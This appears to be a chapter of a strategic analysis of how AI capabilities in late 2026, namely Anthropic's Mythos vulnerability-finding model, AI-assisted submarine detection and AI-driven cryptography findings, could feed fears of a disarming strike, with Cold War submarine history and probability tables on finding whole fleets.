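On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* reports that it had found thousands of *zero-days*, flaws unknown to those who could fix them. About 99 percent of these still had no fix on the day of the announcement. Anthropic engineers without formal security training could ask for an attack program in the evening and have a working one the next morning. Mythos was a general-purpose model, but a rival had reason to fear it for this one ability, as it would fear a narrow AI system.

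Anthropic did not release it to the public, but under *Project Glasswing* (2026) selected organisations could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. All the outside members listed in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* were American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. By June roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October the company opened its strongest models to security professionals who qualified for one of three levels of access.

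From China, this defensive project could look like a threat. In a commentary translated by ChinaTalk, China analysts at the consulting firm IDC noted that Chinese banks, power companies and government offices use much of the software in which Mythos had found flaws. Glasswing's members could learn about a flaw and repair it early, while Chinese companies, which had no access, had to find it themselves. The analysts expected state-backed attacks on China to become more covert and more efficient.

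Their concern was reasonable but somewhat overstated. When Glasswing's members repair an open-source program, anyone can install the new version, including a Chinese bank. The danger lies mainly in the period between discovery and repair, when a few American organisations have a list of flaws that can still be exploited.

Other Chinese commentators were calmer, and few doubted Anthropic's account of what the model could do. A security researcher using the pseudonym Wen'an thought that Mythos mattered mostly because it let unskilled people carry out attacks, and that it was sensible to let large companies repair their systems first. An article in Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, suggested a business motive and compared the restricted access to collecting protection money. None of these commentators discussed nuclear weapons.

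### What China did

The Chinese security company 360 announced that its AI agent had found about 1,000 previously unknown flaws, including some in Microsoft Office. OODA Loop's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reported an analysis of the claim by Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich. A count of flaws does not show how serious they are or whether the agent could turn them into attacks. Still, an American official could read 360's announcement much the way IDC's analysts read Anthropic's. Anthropic's chief executive has suggested that Chinese developers could match Mythos within 6 to 12 months, which fits the short leads outside testers have measured.

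By June, Chinese security companies and leading state universities were building AI agents and training specialists to counter AI-driven attacks, according to *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026).

The Chinese government's anxiety became public in August, before Xi Jinping's planned visit to the United States on 24 September. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* relayed a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Chinese officials saw Mythos as a possible offensive weapon and resented Anthropic's refusal to let China use it even for ordinary purposes. According to the report, the officials were drafting sanctions and restrictions on American AI companies to use only if Washington acted first, and they wanted a friendly mood for Xi's meeting with Donald Trump.

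Beijing may also have overestimated how closely Anthropic and Washington were working together. The Next Web noted that the US government had banned its agencies from using Anthropic's tools, and that the company was fighting the ban in court. Such an overestimate would fit Jervis's finding that governments see their rivals as more coordinated than they are. The fear still had some basis, because the US government could lift the ban or build a similar model of its own.

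In September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in an article about the risks of AI. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reported that Chen thought such models made attacks on China's critical infrastructure cheaper and easier. He did not accuse anyone of using them against China. Chen listed a political risk first, that hostile forces would use AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation. A day later China's internet regulator published a new version of its AI governance framework, which was guidance rather than law.

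Some Chinese engineers also described a race. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the AI company DeepSeek, wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", in a post translated by Zhang (2026) in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu was thinking of competition between companies and of who would control the best AI, and he wanted everyone to have cheap access to it.

None of this reporting mentions a change in China's military posture, such as a nuclear alert, new launch procedures or the movement of missiles. A state could make some of these changes in secret, so the lack of reports is only moderate evidence that nothing happened. According to the public record, the Chinese government took a real capability seriously and responded with security research, guidance and draft sanctions. Its stated concern was infrastructure, and it might have reacted more strongly to an AI that threatened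 its nuclear command system.

### The American outages of November 2026

Two months later the United States had to decide whether it was under attack, when a series of failures hit large American networks in one week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists an outage of Microsoft's email and office services on 11 November, a halt to air traffic on 13 November and banking delays at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November. On 17 November Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had problems.

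The most alarming of the outages halted air traffic. Radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the country's 22 regional control centres, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for about four hours. President Trump heard about it within 30 minutes, according to CBS News' *A timeline of Trump administration's response to FAA ground stop* (2026). *FAA telecom problems that triggered the ground stop were so alarming* (Ma, 2026) reported that the White House Situation Room and the national security agencies responded. Fortune, which published that report, had already run a commentary whose headline linked the outages to a Chinese AI espionage scandal and asked whether there was "a common answer".

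Officials soon leaned towards an accident but were not certain. The homeland security secretary said that evening that it did not look like a cyberattack, but that "there's nothing certain right now". Two days later the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, still did not know the root cause. Ma (2026) reported in *Transportation secretary still doesn't totally rule out that a cyberattack may have hit the FAA* that intelligence agencies had found none of the usual traces of an attack and that the FBI was helping to investigate. It looked suspicious that a router in Texas, installed weeks earlier, had begun flooding the network at the same time as a new one in Arkansas.

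On 1 December, the head of the FAA told Congress that the ground stop began when a technician in El Dorado, Arkansas, forced through the installation of a router on a flawed fibre-optic line. This set off a flood of messages that overwhelmed the network (MPR News, *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*, 2026). L3Harris, the contractor, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Rahmanan (2026), in *The FAA's explanation is more terrifying than a cover-up*, found the accident more disturbing than sabotage because people who were only trying to maintain the system had brought it down. A foreign military planner who saw that maintenance work could bring down the network might become too confident about what a deliberate attack could do.

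The other failures also had ordinary explanations. Microsoft traced its outage to a defect in a network fix, and Apple blamed an internal update. The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by an attack. AI did play an indirect part at the NSA, because AI tools had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and the director of national intelligence said that some NSA systems had failed to restart after the resulting repairs. Hurried patching can cause failures in several places, which can then be mistaken for a coordinated attack.

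There was some reason for suspicion, though. That same month, someone broke into an unclassified CIA system that handles publicly available information, and public reports did not identify the culprit. After a real intrusion among several accidents, it is harder to dismiss the next failure as another accident.

A detailed public explanation of the halt in air traffic took 18 days to appear, longer than the Cuban missile crisis lasted. The FAA could wait because no enemy was threatening to attack. A missile commander with orders like those from the wargame, to retaliate after a successful attack on the command system, might have had only minutes to decide whether a flood of messages came from an enemy or a badly installed router.

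## Fear that submarines can be found

Submarine detection threatens the weapons most likely to survive a first strike, whereas a cyberattack might stop a launch order. Navies have hunted submarines since the First World War, so AI would mostly improve existing methods. Experts disagree about how large the improvement will be and whether it could ever let an attacker destroy a whole fleet at once.

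### How navies look for submarines

Light and radar waves fade quickly in seawater, but sound travels a long way, so most submarine hunting depends on sound. *Passive sonar* uses underwater microphones (hydrophones) to pick up the noise of a submarine's pumps, gears and propeller. It makes no sound, so it does not warn the submarine. A single passive sonar usually gives the direction of a noise but not its distance, so the hunter has to manoeuvre to work out a position. Quieter machinery has shortened the range of passive sonar. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites this collision and one other to show how hard submarines are to detect, even from other submarines.

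*Active sonar* sends out a pulse of sound and detects the echo, so it can find a submarine that makes no noise. However, the submarine can usually hear the pulse from much further away than the hunter can detect the echo, which gives the submarine time to leave.

A submarine's steel hull also distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and patrol aircraft carry instruments to detect this. The distortion weakens with roughly the cube of the distance, so a detector a thousand times more sensitive would have only ten times the range. It would also pick up more magnetic noise from rocks, waves and the aircraft itself.

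Satellites can use radar to look for traces of a submarine's wake on the surface, or shine a laser into the water and measure the reflection (*lidar*). A missile submarine on patrol moves slowly and stays deep, so it leaves little or no trace on the surface. Clouds block lasers, and Stefanick cites cloud cover of 50 to nearly 80 percent over the Taiwan Strait.

Machine learning could help with all of these methods, but it cannot recover a signal that never reached the sensor.

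| Method | What machine learning could add | What would still limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Passive sonar | Recognises faint machinery sounds in hours of noise | A very quiet boat in a noisy sea |
| Active sonar | Tells a hull's echo from the echoes of rocks and fish | The pulse still warns the submarine |
| Magnetic detectors | Subtracts the background from rocks and the aircraft | Short range |
| Satellite radar | Separates submarine wakes from ships' wakes and natural waves | Deep, slow boats leave little trace |
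| Lidar | Rejects misleading reflections | Clouds and murky water |
| All methods together | Combines several weak readings into one estimate | Large areas with no sensors |

Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, thinks the last row matters most. In *Transparent Sea* (2024), he told Breaking Defense that navies have enough good sensors, but that the sensors produce too much messy data for people to sort through.

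Much of the sorting is rejecting false alarms. Detection software has to decide whether each sound is a submarine or noise. Suppose it makes a million decisions an hour and wrongly reports a submarine once in 100,000. It would still raise 240 false alarms a day while searching for perhaps five submarines. Operators can make the software less sensitive, but then it misses more submarines. Better software reduces this trade-off but does not remove it. Stefanick notes that published neural networks still do worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise, and that the most successful ones also draw on ocean physics and older signal processing.

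### From one submarine to a whole fleet

A navy that detects a submarine knows only that something is there. It then has to locate the boat closely enough to aim a weapon, and keep tracking it, perhaps for weeks, because the order to attack could come at any time. It also has to hit every boat at almost the same moment, since the loss of one could prompt the others to fire.

Suppose an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each of ten submarines at sea, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. On average one boat would survive, and a Chinese Jin-class boat, which is not the largest type, carries 12 missiles. If retaliation would do 1,000 units of damage, as in the earlier examples, the attacker would need a prize worth about 1,870 to justify the strike, compared with about 111 against a single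 boat. The attacker would need about a 99 percent chance against each boat to have a 90 percent chance of destroying all ten.

Even a 90 percent chance of destroying each boat is generous, because several steps have to succeed. If detection, location, tracking and the final attack each work 90 percent of the time, the chance of destroying any one boat is only 66 percent.

| Submarines at sea | All destroyed, at 90% each | All destroyed, at 66% each | All destroyed, at 50% each |
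|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 66% | 50% |
| 2 | 81% | 43% | 25% |
| 5 | 59% | 12% | 3% |
| 10 | 35% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

The chances of finding each submarine may not be independent, as with backup routes for a launch order. If every boat in a class has the same noisy pump, a program that has learned the pump's sound might find them all. This dependence could also ruin the attack, because a decoy that fooled the program once would probably fool it everywhere.

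Stefanick shows how long the search alone could take. In his example, the US Navy looks for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of sea. It has ten attack submarines, each moving at 10 kilometres an hour and detecting everything within 10 kilometres, with no false alarms. It also knows which fifth of the area each target is in, and nobody interferes with the search.

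If the targets stayed still, two hunters could sweep each area in 63 days. Moving targets can slip into water that the hunters have already searched. By the standard formula for a random search, the chance of having found a given boat after $t$ days is then about

$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-t/63}$$

After 60 days, the chance of having found all five boats is only about 10 percent. After 180 days, it is about 77 percent, and the chance of having found any given boat is about 95 percent.

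A crisis might allow much less time. The next table applies the same formula to a search of 13 days, the length of the Cuban missile crisis, and shows what would happen if AI extended the detection range.

| Detection range | Chance of finding a given boat in 13 days | Chance of finding all five |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 19% | 0.02% |
| 20 km | 34% | 0.4% |
| 40 km | 56% | 6% |
| 100 km | 87% | 51% |

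Doubling sonar's detection range would be a great engineering success, but it would hardly change an attacker's chance of finding the whole fleet. The attacker would need roughly a tenfold increase to have an even chance, and would still have to track the submarines and sink them.

An attacker could avoid having to search for submarines by following each one from the moment it left port. That would occupy many attack submarines in peacetime, and the other navy can search behind its own departing boats for followers. Underwater drones are cheaper, but their batteries run down, so they would have to follow a boat in relays. Stefanick calculates that covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 100,000 drones if they could signal to one another over 10 kilometres.

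### Will the oceans become transparent?

The most thorough recent study, *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026), examined the technologies predicted to expose submarines and found that only AI processing of passive sonar would improve detection. It concluded that the improvement would be incremental and that a threat to missile submarines was highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

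Sanchez had explained the method in a talk, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies* (SSBN means a ballistic missile submarine). He made order-of-magnitude estimates for each technology, which are enough to show whether it is close to working or very far off. Quantum sensors and advanced hydrophones did not address the problems that currently limit detection. Satellite sensors and lidar would need advances far beyond what seemed plausible. AI could improve detection by passive sonar, but the published results suggested gradual progress.

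Rough estimates are convincing when a technology falls far short, as lidar does. They are less convincing for passive sonar, where AI already helps and the best results are probably secret. Sanchez relied on the unclassified literature, but a navy with decades of recordings of its rival's submarines could train better models than any university.

David Stupples, who directs electronic warfare research at City St George's, University of London, expects much faster change. He thinks that by the 2030s sensors may make the oceans as transparent as radar made the skies in the 20th century. In his forecast, satellites flag anomalies, swarms of drone boats investigate them, and internet cables on the seabed also serve as microphones. AI continuously combines the readings and predicts where a submarine will go next. Stupples admits that this is still technically ambitious. His best practical example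 is the US Navy's uncrewed ship Sea Hunter, which has followed a diesel-electric submarine for long periods. Finding a nuclear-powered submarine whose position nobody knows is much harder.

Stupples is right that combined sensors may achieve more than a survey of single technologies would suggest. However, a network covering an ocean would need a great many sensors, along with communications and maintenance. Stefanick argues that other states would see anyone building it and could prepare jammers and decoys. He expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, partly because better sensors also help the defender. A navy can install sensors more easily and collect far more training data near its own coast than near an enemy's.

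Stefanick's point about visibility is less reassuring for better software, the one improvement Sanchez expects, because a navy could install it on its existing hydrophones without outsiders noticing.

Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues made the most pessimistic academic forecast in *Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 study for the Australian National University. They judged that the oceans were at least likely to become transparent by the 2050s. They considered broad areas of science rather than particular devices, and used intelligence-analysis software to combine uncertain evidence into probabilities. In their estimate, better ways of hiding would only reduce the chance of detection from "very likely" to "likely".

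This forecast partly conflicts with Sanchez's but not with Stefanick's, whose 20 years end in the mid-2040s. Submarines that enter service in the 2030s will still be at sea in the 2050s, so their designers have reason to take the Australian warning seriously. The warning gives a government little reason to fear a disarming strike now. The software makes expert judgements consistent, but it cannot show that anyone will invent a sensor that works.

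### The Chinese claim of 5 percent survival

The Chinese study that gave a submarine a 5 percent chance of escape was published in August 2025 in the journal *Electronics Optics & Control*. Its lead author was an engineer named Meng Hao, according to Chen. DW reported that the system could adapt when a submarine zigzagged or released decoys, and could turn complex data into simple instructions for the crew hunting the submarine.

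Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal examined the claim in RUSI's *Chinese Submarine Warfare* (2025). The simulation assumed that several layers of connected sensors were in place, and presumably that the hunters had detailed data on the target's sound. Black and Kaushal thought it supported the idea of a layered defence but did not show that a working one existed. The reports did not show that China had built and tested the necessary sensors and underwater communications. The system would be most useful in straits and in waters that China already controls.

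The 5 percent figure therefore describes a submarine that has entered a well-prepared trap. If ten boats did so, the hunters would have about a 60 percent chance of getting them all. But American missile submarines do not need to go near such a trap, since they patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific.

China is nevertheless building parts of such a network. Asia Times describes a "Transparent Ocean" programme of satellites, uncrewed boats, underwater gliders and seabed sensors. In *Statement for the Record*, Erickson (2026) told a US congressional commission that China's submarine hunting was uneven but improving, and much weaker beyond the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. In *Testimony* to the same commission, Horowitz (2026) warned that Chinese underwater drones could become a growing problem in narrow waters such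 as the Taiwan Strait.

The sensors would mainly endanger American attack submarines that would help defend Taiwan. They would also protect China's missile submarines, which could make Beijing less anxious about its deterrent. A planner in Washington who heard only the 5 percent figure could mistake this coastal defence for a threat to American missile submarines.

### How the Soviet Union learned that its submarines were exposed

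The United States once had a version of the ability to find submarines that states now fear. In the early 1950s its navy developed the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), a network of hydrophones that used newly discovered paths of sound through the ocean, according to the Naval Submarine League. When Soviet Yankee-class missile submarines began to patrol in the late 1960s, they had to cross the open ocean because their missiles could not reach most American targets from Soviet waters.

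In *Cold War Cat and Mouse Part I*, Polmar and Moore describe how the Americans followed Soviet missile submarines. Satellites and Norwegian listening posts gave warning that a boat was about to leave port. The SOSUS hydrophone network picked it up off northern Norway or in the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. An American attack submarine then tried to stay behind it throughout its patrol. In 1978 USS Batfish, towing a 1,100-foot line of hydrophones, intercepted a Yankee-class submarine in the Norwegian Sea and followed it for 44 days.

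The trailing was so secret that even top-secret navy documents did not mention it until the late 1970s. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet whom Stefanick quotes, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Long and Green argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that American efforts to track submarines and mobile missiles achieved far more than most scholars realised. Outside experts have underestimated secret tracking before, which is a reason for some caution about Sanchez's conclusion.

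According to a book passage in *Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war* (2015), the American advantage depended on three conditions, none of which lasted. Soviet boats had to stay noisy, their commanders had to remain unaware of how often the Americans followed them, and the boats had to keep patrolling in open seas.

A spy ring was part of the reason. In October 1967 John Walker, a US Navy communications officer who was in debt, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington with the next month's settings for a naval encryption machine. USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014) recounts that he kept selling secrets until his arrest in 1985 and recruited his brother, his son and a friend. The CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* states that the ring let the Soviet Union decipher secure US Navy communications from 1967 to 1984. According to Station HYPO, a website on the history of naval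 codebreaking, the ring also gave away the locations of hydrophones that tracked Soviet submarines.

How much difference Walker's spying made is uncertain. He claimed to have supplied mostly old encryption settings, though few commentators believe this. Dismukes (2020), in *The Return of Great-Power Competition*, writes that the Soviet navy knew from everyday encounters at sea as well as from spies that Western submarines were quieter than its own. American officials had also hinted publicly since 1970 that they meant to attack Soviet missile submarines. The spy ring probably gave Moscow details and confidence about a problem it already suspected.

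Moscow made its submarines quieter. Some naval circles supposedly nicknamed the improved Victor III attack submarines after Walker, according to The National Interest's *The Soviet Navy Had Help in Building This Submarine* (2020). Moscow also changed where its missile submarines operated. The first Delta-class boat entered service in 1973 with intercontinental missiles, so it did not have to cross the Atlantic. The Soviet navy could keep its missile boats in seas close to home, which naval writers call *bastions*, and protect them with its other ships. The missile was probably in development before Walker entered the embassy, so his reports cannot explain the whole change.

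American intelligence took years to understand this response. According to Dismukes, analysts who read Soviet military writings had identified the bastions by the early 1970s, but naval intelligence ignored their finding until secret sources confirmed it in 1980–81. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, heard about the bastions in August 1981 and could hardly believe that the Soviets would use their navy so defensively. In 1986 the US Navy announced a strategy of attacking Soviet missile submarines inside the bastions during a conventional war. Critics condemned the strategy as likely to lead to nuclear war.

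So when the Soviet Union discovered a real, hidden American advantage, it adapted instead of going to war. This was easier because it had a large force of land-based missiles and could still retaliate if it lost every submarine. It also learned of the problem gradually and outside a major crisis, and a new missile gave it a practical remedy. A state without these advantages might react less calmly.

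### What a state with exposed submarines might do

Given time, such a state would probably follow the Soviet example and keep its missile submarines in defended seas, where it could use mines, aircraft and fixed sensors against intruders. China and Russia already do this, although the ships that guard those seas cannot fight elsewhere. The state could also use decoys, which are quicker to produce than new submarines. A simple decoy only has to play a recording of a submarine through a powerful underwater loudspeaker. The state could also build more land-based missiles so that it depended less on its submarines.

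The choices are worse in a crisis. Sending every available submarine to sea makes it harder for an enemy to destroy them all. If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each boat, adding three boats to two already on patrol lowers its chance of destroying all of them from 81 to 59 percent. But satellites can watch submarines leaving port, and a rival may think they are preparing to attack. The government might also adopt launch on warning for its land-based missiles, or let submarine captains fire without a further order if they lost contact. Some vulnerable teams in the wargame with 580 players delegated launch authority similarly.

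Asia Times also suggests that China might fire the missiles on its submarines if it thought the United States was about to destroy them. This is possible, but it would be close to suicidal while China still had missiles on land, because firing a few missiles would invite the retaliation that its whole arsenal is meant to deter. A smaller nuclear response at sea is easier to imagine. Dismukes thinks a successful American campaign against Russian missile submarines would almost certainly lead Russia to use nuclear anti-submarine weapons.

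Such a campaign might not even be deliberate, because a navy hunting attack submarines in a conventional war could sink a missile submarine in the same waters. China probably uses the South China Sea as a bastion for its missile submarines, and at least 11 American nuclear attack submarines operated there in 2024, according to a Chinese think tank's count reported by Asia Times.

Countries with few submarines on patrol are the most exposed. DW lists about 14 American and 16 Russian missile submarines, at least seven Chinese, and four each for Britain and France. Many are in port at any time, where satellites can see them and ordinary missiles can hit them. Britain and France normally have only one or two at sea, so an attacker might need to find just one boat. India's fleet is also very small. China's submarines are noisier than American ones and must pass through narrow straits to reach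 the open Pacific, but China also has many missiles on land. France and India also have other ways to deliver nuclear weapons.

Britain has the fewest alternatives to its submarines. The threat to them comes mainly from Russia, so sensors off the Chinese coast matter little to Britain. Stefanick thinks that Russian submarines are highly unlikely to find and track American missile boats, and British boats are probably about as hard to find. But if a British government became convinced that Russia was following its one boat on patrol, it would have no silos or nuclear bombers to rely on while it checked.

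## Fear that codes can be broken

Codebreaking is the hardest of the three feared capabilities to notice. A submarine crew may eventually hear a boat following it, and technicians sometimes find an intruder's program, but an enemy who records radio signals and deciphers them at home leaves no trace. In 2026, American AI companies found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, which gave this fear a solid basis.

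### What a rival could read, forge and store

Military messages can reveal plans, readiness and the positions of forces. Missile submarines reveal less than most units because on patrol they listen for orders and almost never transmit. A rival could still learn something from those orders and from the messages of the ships and aircraft that protect the submarines. If deciphered messages shrank the search area in Stefanick's example to a tenth, the chance of finding all five submarines within 13 days would rise from almost nothing to about half. Sonar with ten times the range would give the same gain.

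Cryptography also proves who sent a message. A rival that could forge this proof, called a digital signature, might send false orders or a harmful software update that a radar would accept as genuine. An order to launch nuclear weapons would be harder to fake. American missile crews, for example, compare the code in a launch message with codes they keep locked in a safe.

A rival can also record messages that it can't yet read and decipher them years later, a practice known as "store now, decrypt later". CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* covered a warning in December 2026 that America's adversaries were already doing this. The mathematician Michele Mosca reduced the problem to an inequality. Let $x$ be the number of years a message has to stay secret, $y$ the years it will take to replace the cipher, and $z$ the years until someone can break it. The owner is already late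 if

$$x + y > z$$

Suppose that replacing a cipher takes 9 years and the old one is broken in 15. Patrol orders that matter for six months are safe, because even those sent just before the replacement is finished stop mattering after 9.5 years. Data on the sound of a submarine class that will serve for 30 years are not safe, because data sent that late would have to stay secret until year 39. A new cipher does not protect messages that a rival has already recorded.

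### Shared keys and public keys

The two ends of a military radio link often hold the same secret key, which a courier or a special loading device delivered in advance. AES, the most common cipher that uses a shared key, can use a 256-bit key, which has $2^{256}$ possible values. A quantum computer could in theory find the right one in about $2^{128}$ steps, but even at a billion billion steps a second this would take around ten trillion years. A *one-time pad*, a random key as long as the message and used only once, is impossible to break even in principle.

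Shared keys don't suit the internet, because a shopper can't visit every shop beforehand to exchange one. *Public-key* methods let strangers agree on a key over an open line, and they also provide digital signatures. In RSA, one of the two main families, the owner multiplies two secret prime numbers and publishes the result. Factoring 3,337 into 47 times 71 is easy, but nobody has published a practical way to factor a well-chosen number of 600 digits. The other family, elliptic-curve cryptography, relies on a different problem and needs shorter keys.

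Public-key methods are more exposed because each depends on a single structured mathematical problem staying hard. A large enough quantum computer could solve the problems behind both families, a danger that NSA (2022) cited when it announced new requirements for classified and military networks. A mathematician or an AI might also find a shortcut that works on ordinary computers. AES scrambles a message in many rounds and has less structure for such a shortcut to exploit, though nobody has proved that none exists.

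A break in public-key cryptography would expose banks and government email before it exposed a submarine's radio link. It would also put some military communications at risk, because some military systems use public-key methods to deliver their shared keys and contractors often rely on ordinary internet encryption. Spies can also steal shared keys, as the Walker ring did.

*Post-quantum cryptography* replaces current public-key methods with others that should resist quantum computers. The main American standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, are based on problems about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

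### From private warnings to the lattice papers

AI gave the US government another reason to speed up the preparations it was already making for quantum computers. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gave agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the most important systems had earlier deadlines, 2030 for key agreement and 2031 for digital signatures.

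Private talks with the AI companies began that summer. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

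Officials asked the companies to pause the work. According to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's cryptography research nearly stopped in November. VandeHei wrote that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the work. A method for breaking a cipher may fit on a few pages that a spy could copy, whereas a submarine tracker needs sensors across an ocean.

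The public knew nothing about the pause when rumours spread in late November. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) recall speculation that AI had nearly solved P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. A practical method for solving all such problems quickly would undermine most encryption. There were also rumours that Anthropic had broken RSA. In *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, Faisal (2026) notes that the NSA had asked for the pause before those rumours began.

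On 30 November Anthropic published an attack on lattice problems of the kind behind the new standards. It had shared the results two weeks earlier with outside experts, who published their assessment the same day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack needed a large quantum computer and, against ML-KEM and ML-DSA, vastly more computation than older attacks that were already far beyond practical reach. The attack mattered in theory because longer keys would add much less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed. The panel expected improvements to the attack but advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards, since a quantum computer would break the old methods far more easily. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agreed that the results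 did not break lattice-based cryptography.

### The first week of December

On 2 December the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", which together with quantum computing posed a "significant threat". On the same day, the NSA and two other government offices said in a joint statement that the discoveries did not present an "immediate and widespread threat", and neither statement named a cipher.

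Eight companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, endorsed the government's advice. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto quoted the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti, who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

Many people were confused because Monday's news was about an attack on the new ciphers, yet on Wednesday the NSA was urging operators to adopt them faster. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. An American official assured Caputo and colleagues that bank accounts were not being drained and people did not need to hoard food.

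OpenAI and Anthropic cleared up part of the confusion in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some internet cryptography while testing unreleased models, and that they had promptly told the government. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies kept their methods and exact discovery dates secret, and said they would move their own systems to the new ciphers by mid-2027.

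VandeHei's account of the pause appeared the next day. On 7 December Reuters added that the NSA was considering stricter controls, such as requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and having the agency see any significant codebreaking result first. It was unclear whether these would become formal rules. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the plan would fail because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

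### What the companies found and what others assumed

Because no cipher was named, outsiders looked for clues in the NSA's guidance. The agency told operators to remove several methods, including some that protect websites, software and cryptocurrencies, but suggested RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a possible stopgap. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, inferred that someone had probably broken or badly weakened 256-bit elliptic curves. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes his argument that the attack must work on ordinary computers, since a new quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without big progress in quantum hardware too.

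The inference is reasonable but uncertain. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance did not describe the listed methods as broken, and that US national security systems were not supposed to use them anyway.

Soghoian (2026) adds in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that one common elliptic curve, P-256, was "broken". Cryptographers would use that word even if an attack took $2^{100}$ steps instead of the expected $2^{128}$ or so. At a billion billion steps a second, that attack would still take about 40,000 years.

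Investors and commentators were less careful. Segal's *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* observed that many people took the warning to mean that current encryption was already at risk, and the price of bitcoin fell. According to a report that Tsai quotes, within hours of the warning someone moved 200 bitcoins from four wallets inactive for nearly 17 years into more secure ones.

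| Claim | Basis by 7 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI companies found weaknesses in some encryption now in use | OpenAI, Anthropic, and US and British officials confirmed it |
| The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards | OpenAI and Anthropic stated it |
| AI companies could break encryption with enough computing power | VandeHei reported it as the companies' own belief |
| The weak ciphers are 256-bit elliptic curves | Valsorda inferred it, and Schneier's unnamed source supported it for P-256 |
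| AI has broken RSA | Rumour, which fits poorly with the NSA's advice to use longer RSA keys as a stopgap |
| A foreign government can exploit the same weaknesses | No public evidence |

### How the disclosures could look from abroad

Press coverage up to 7 December contained no official Chinese or Russian response. The closest was ИноСМИ's *Вашингтон забил тревогу. Секретные данные США под угрозой* (2026), a Russian translation of the joint American statement, published on a state-owned website. Its headline, which means "Washington has sounded the alarm. Secret US data under threat", is weak evidence of what the Kremlin thought, because an editor chose it.

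Both governments had reason to worry about their own secrets too. American companies had found a weakness in common ciphers, told the NSA and kept the method secret. They were hurrying to replace their ciphers, and anyone who knew the method might be able to use it against countries that were slower to do so. China's national public-key standard uses 256-bit elliptic curves, and Russia's signature standard allows them, so if Valsorda is right, the weakness may well extend to both.

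Soghoian also raises the possibility that the NSA found these weaknesses long ago and kept quiet to exploit them. Only people with access to classified information can know whether it did. A Chinese analyst could not rule this out, but should also consider that the NSA's public warning about the weaknesses helped every country protect itself. An agency relying on them for a surprise attack would have had good reason to say nothing.

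### Enigma and the cost of too little fear

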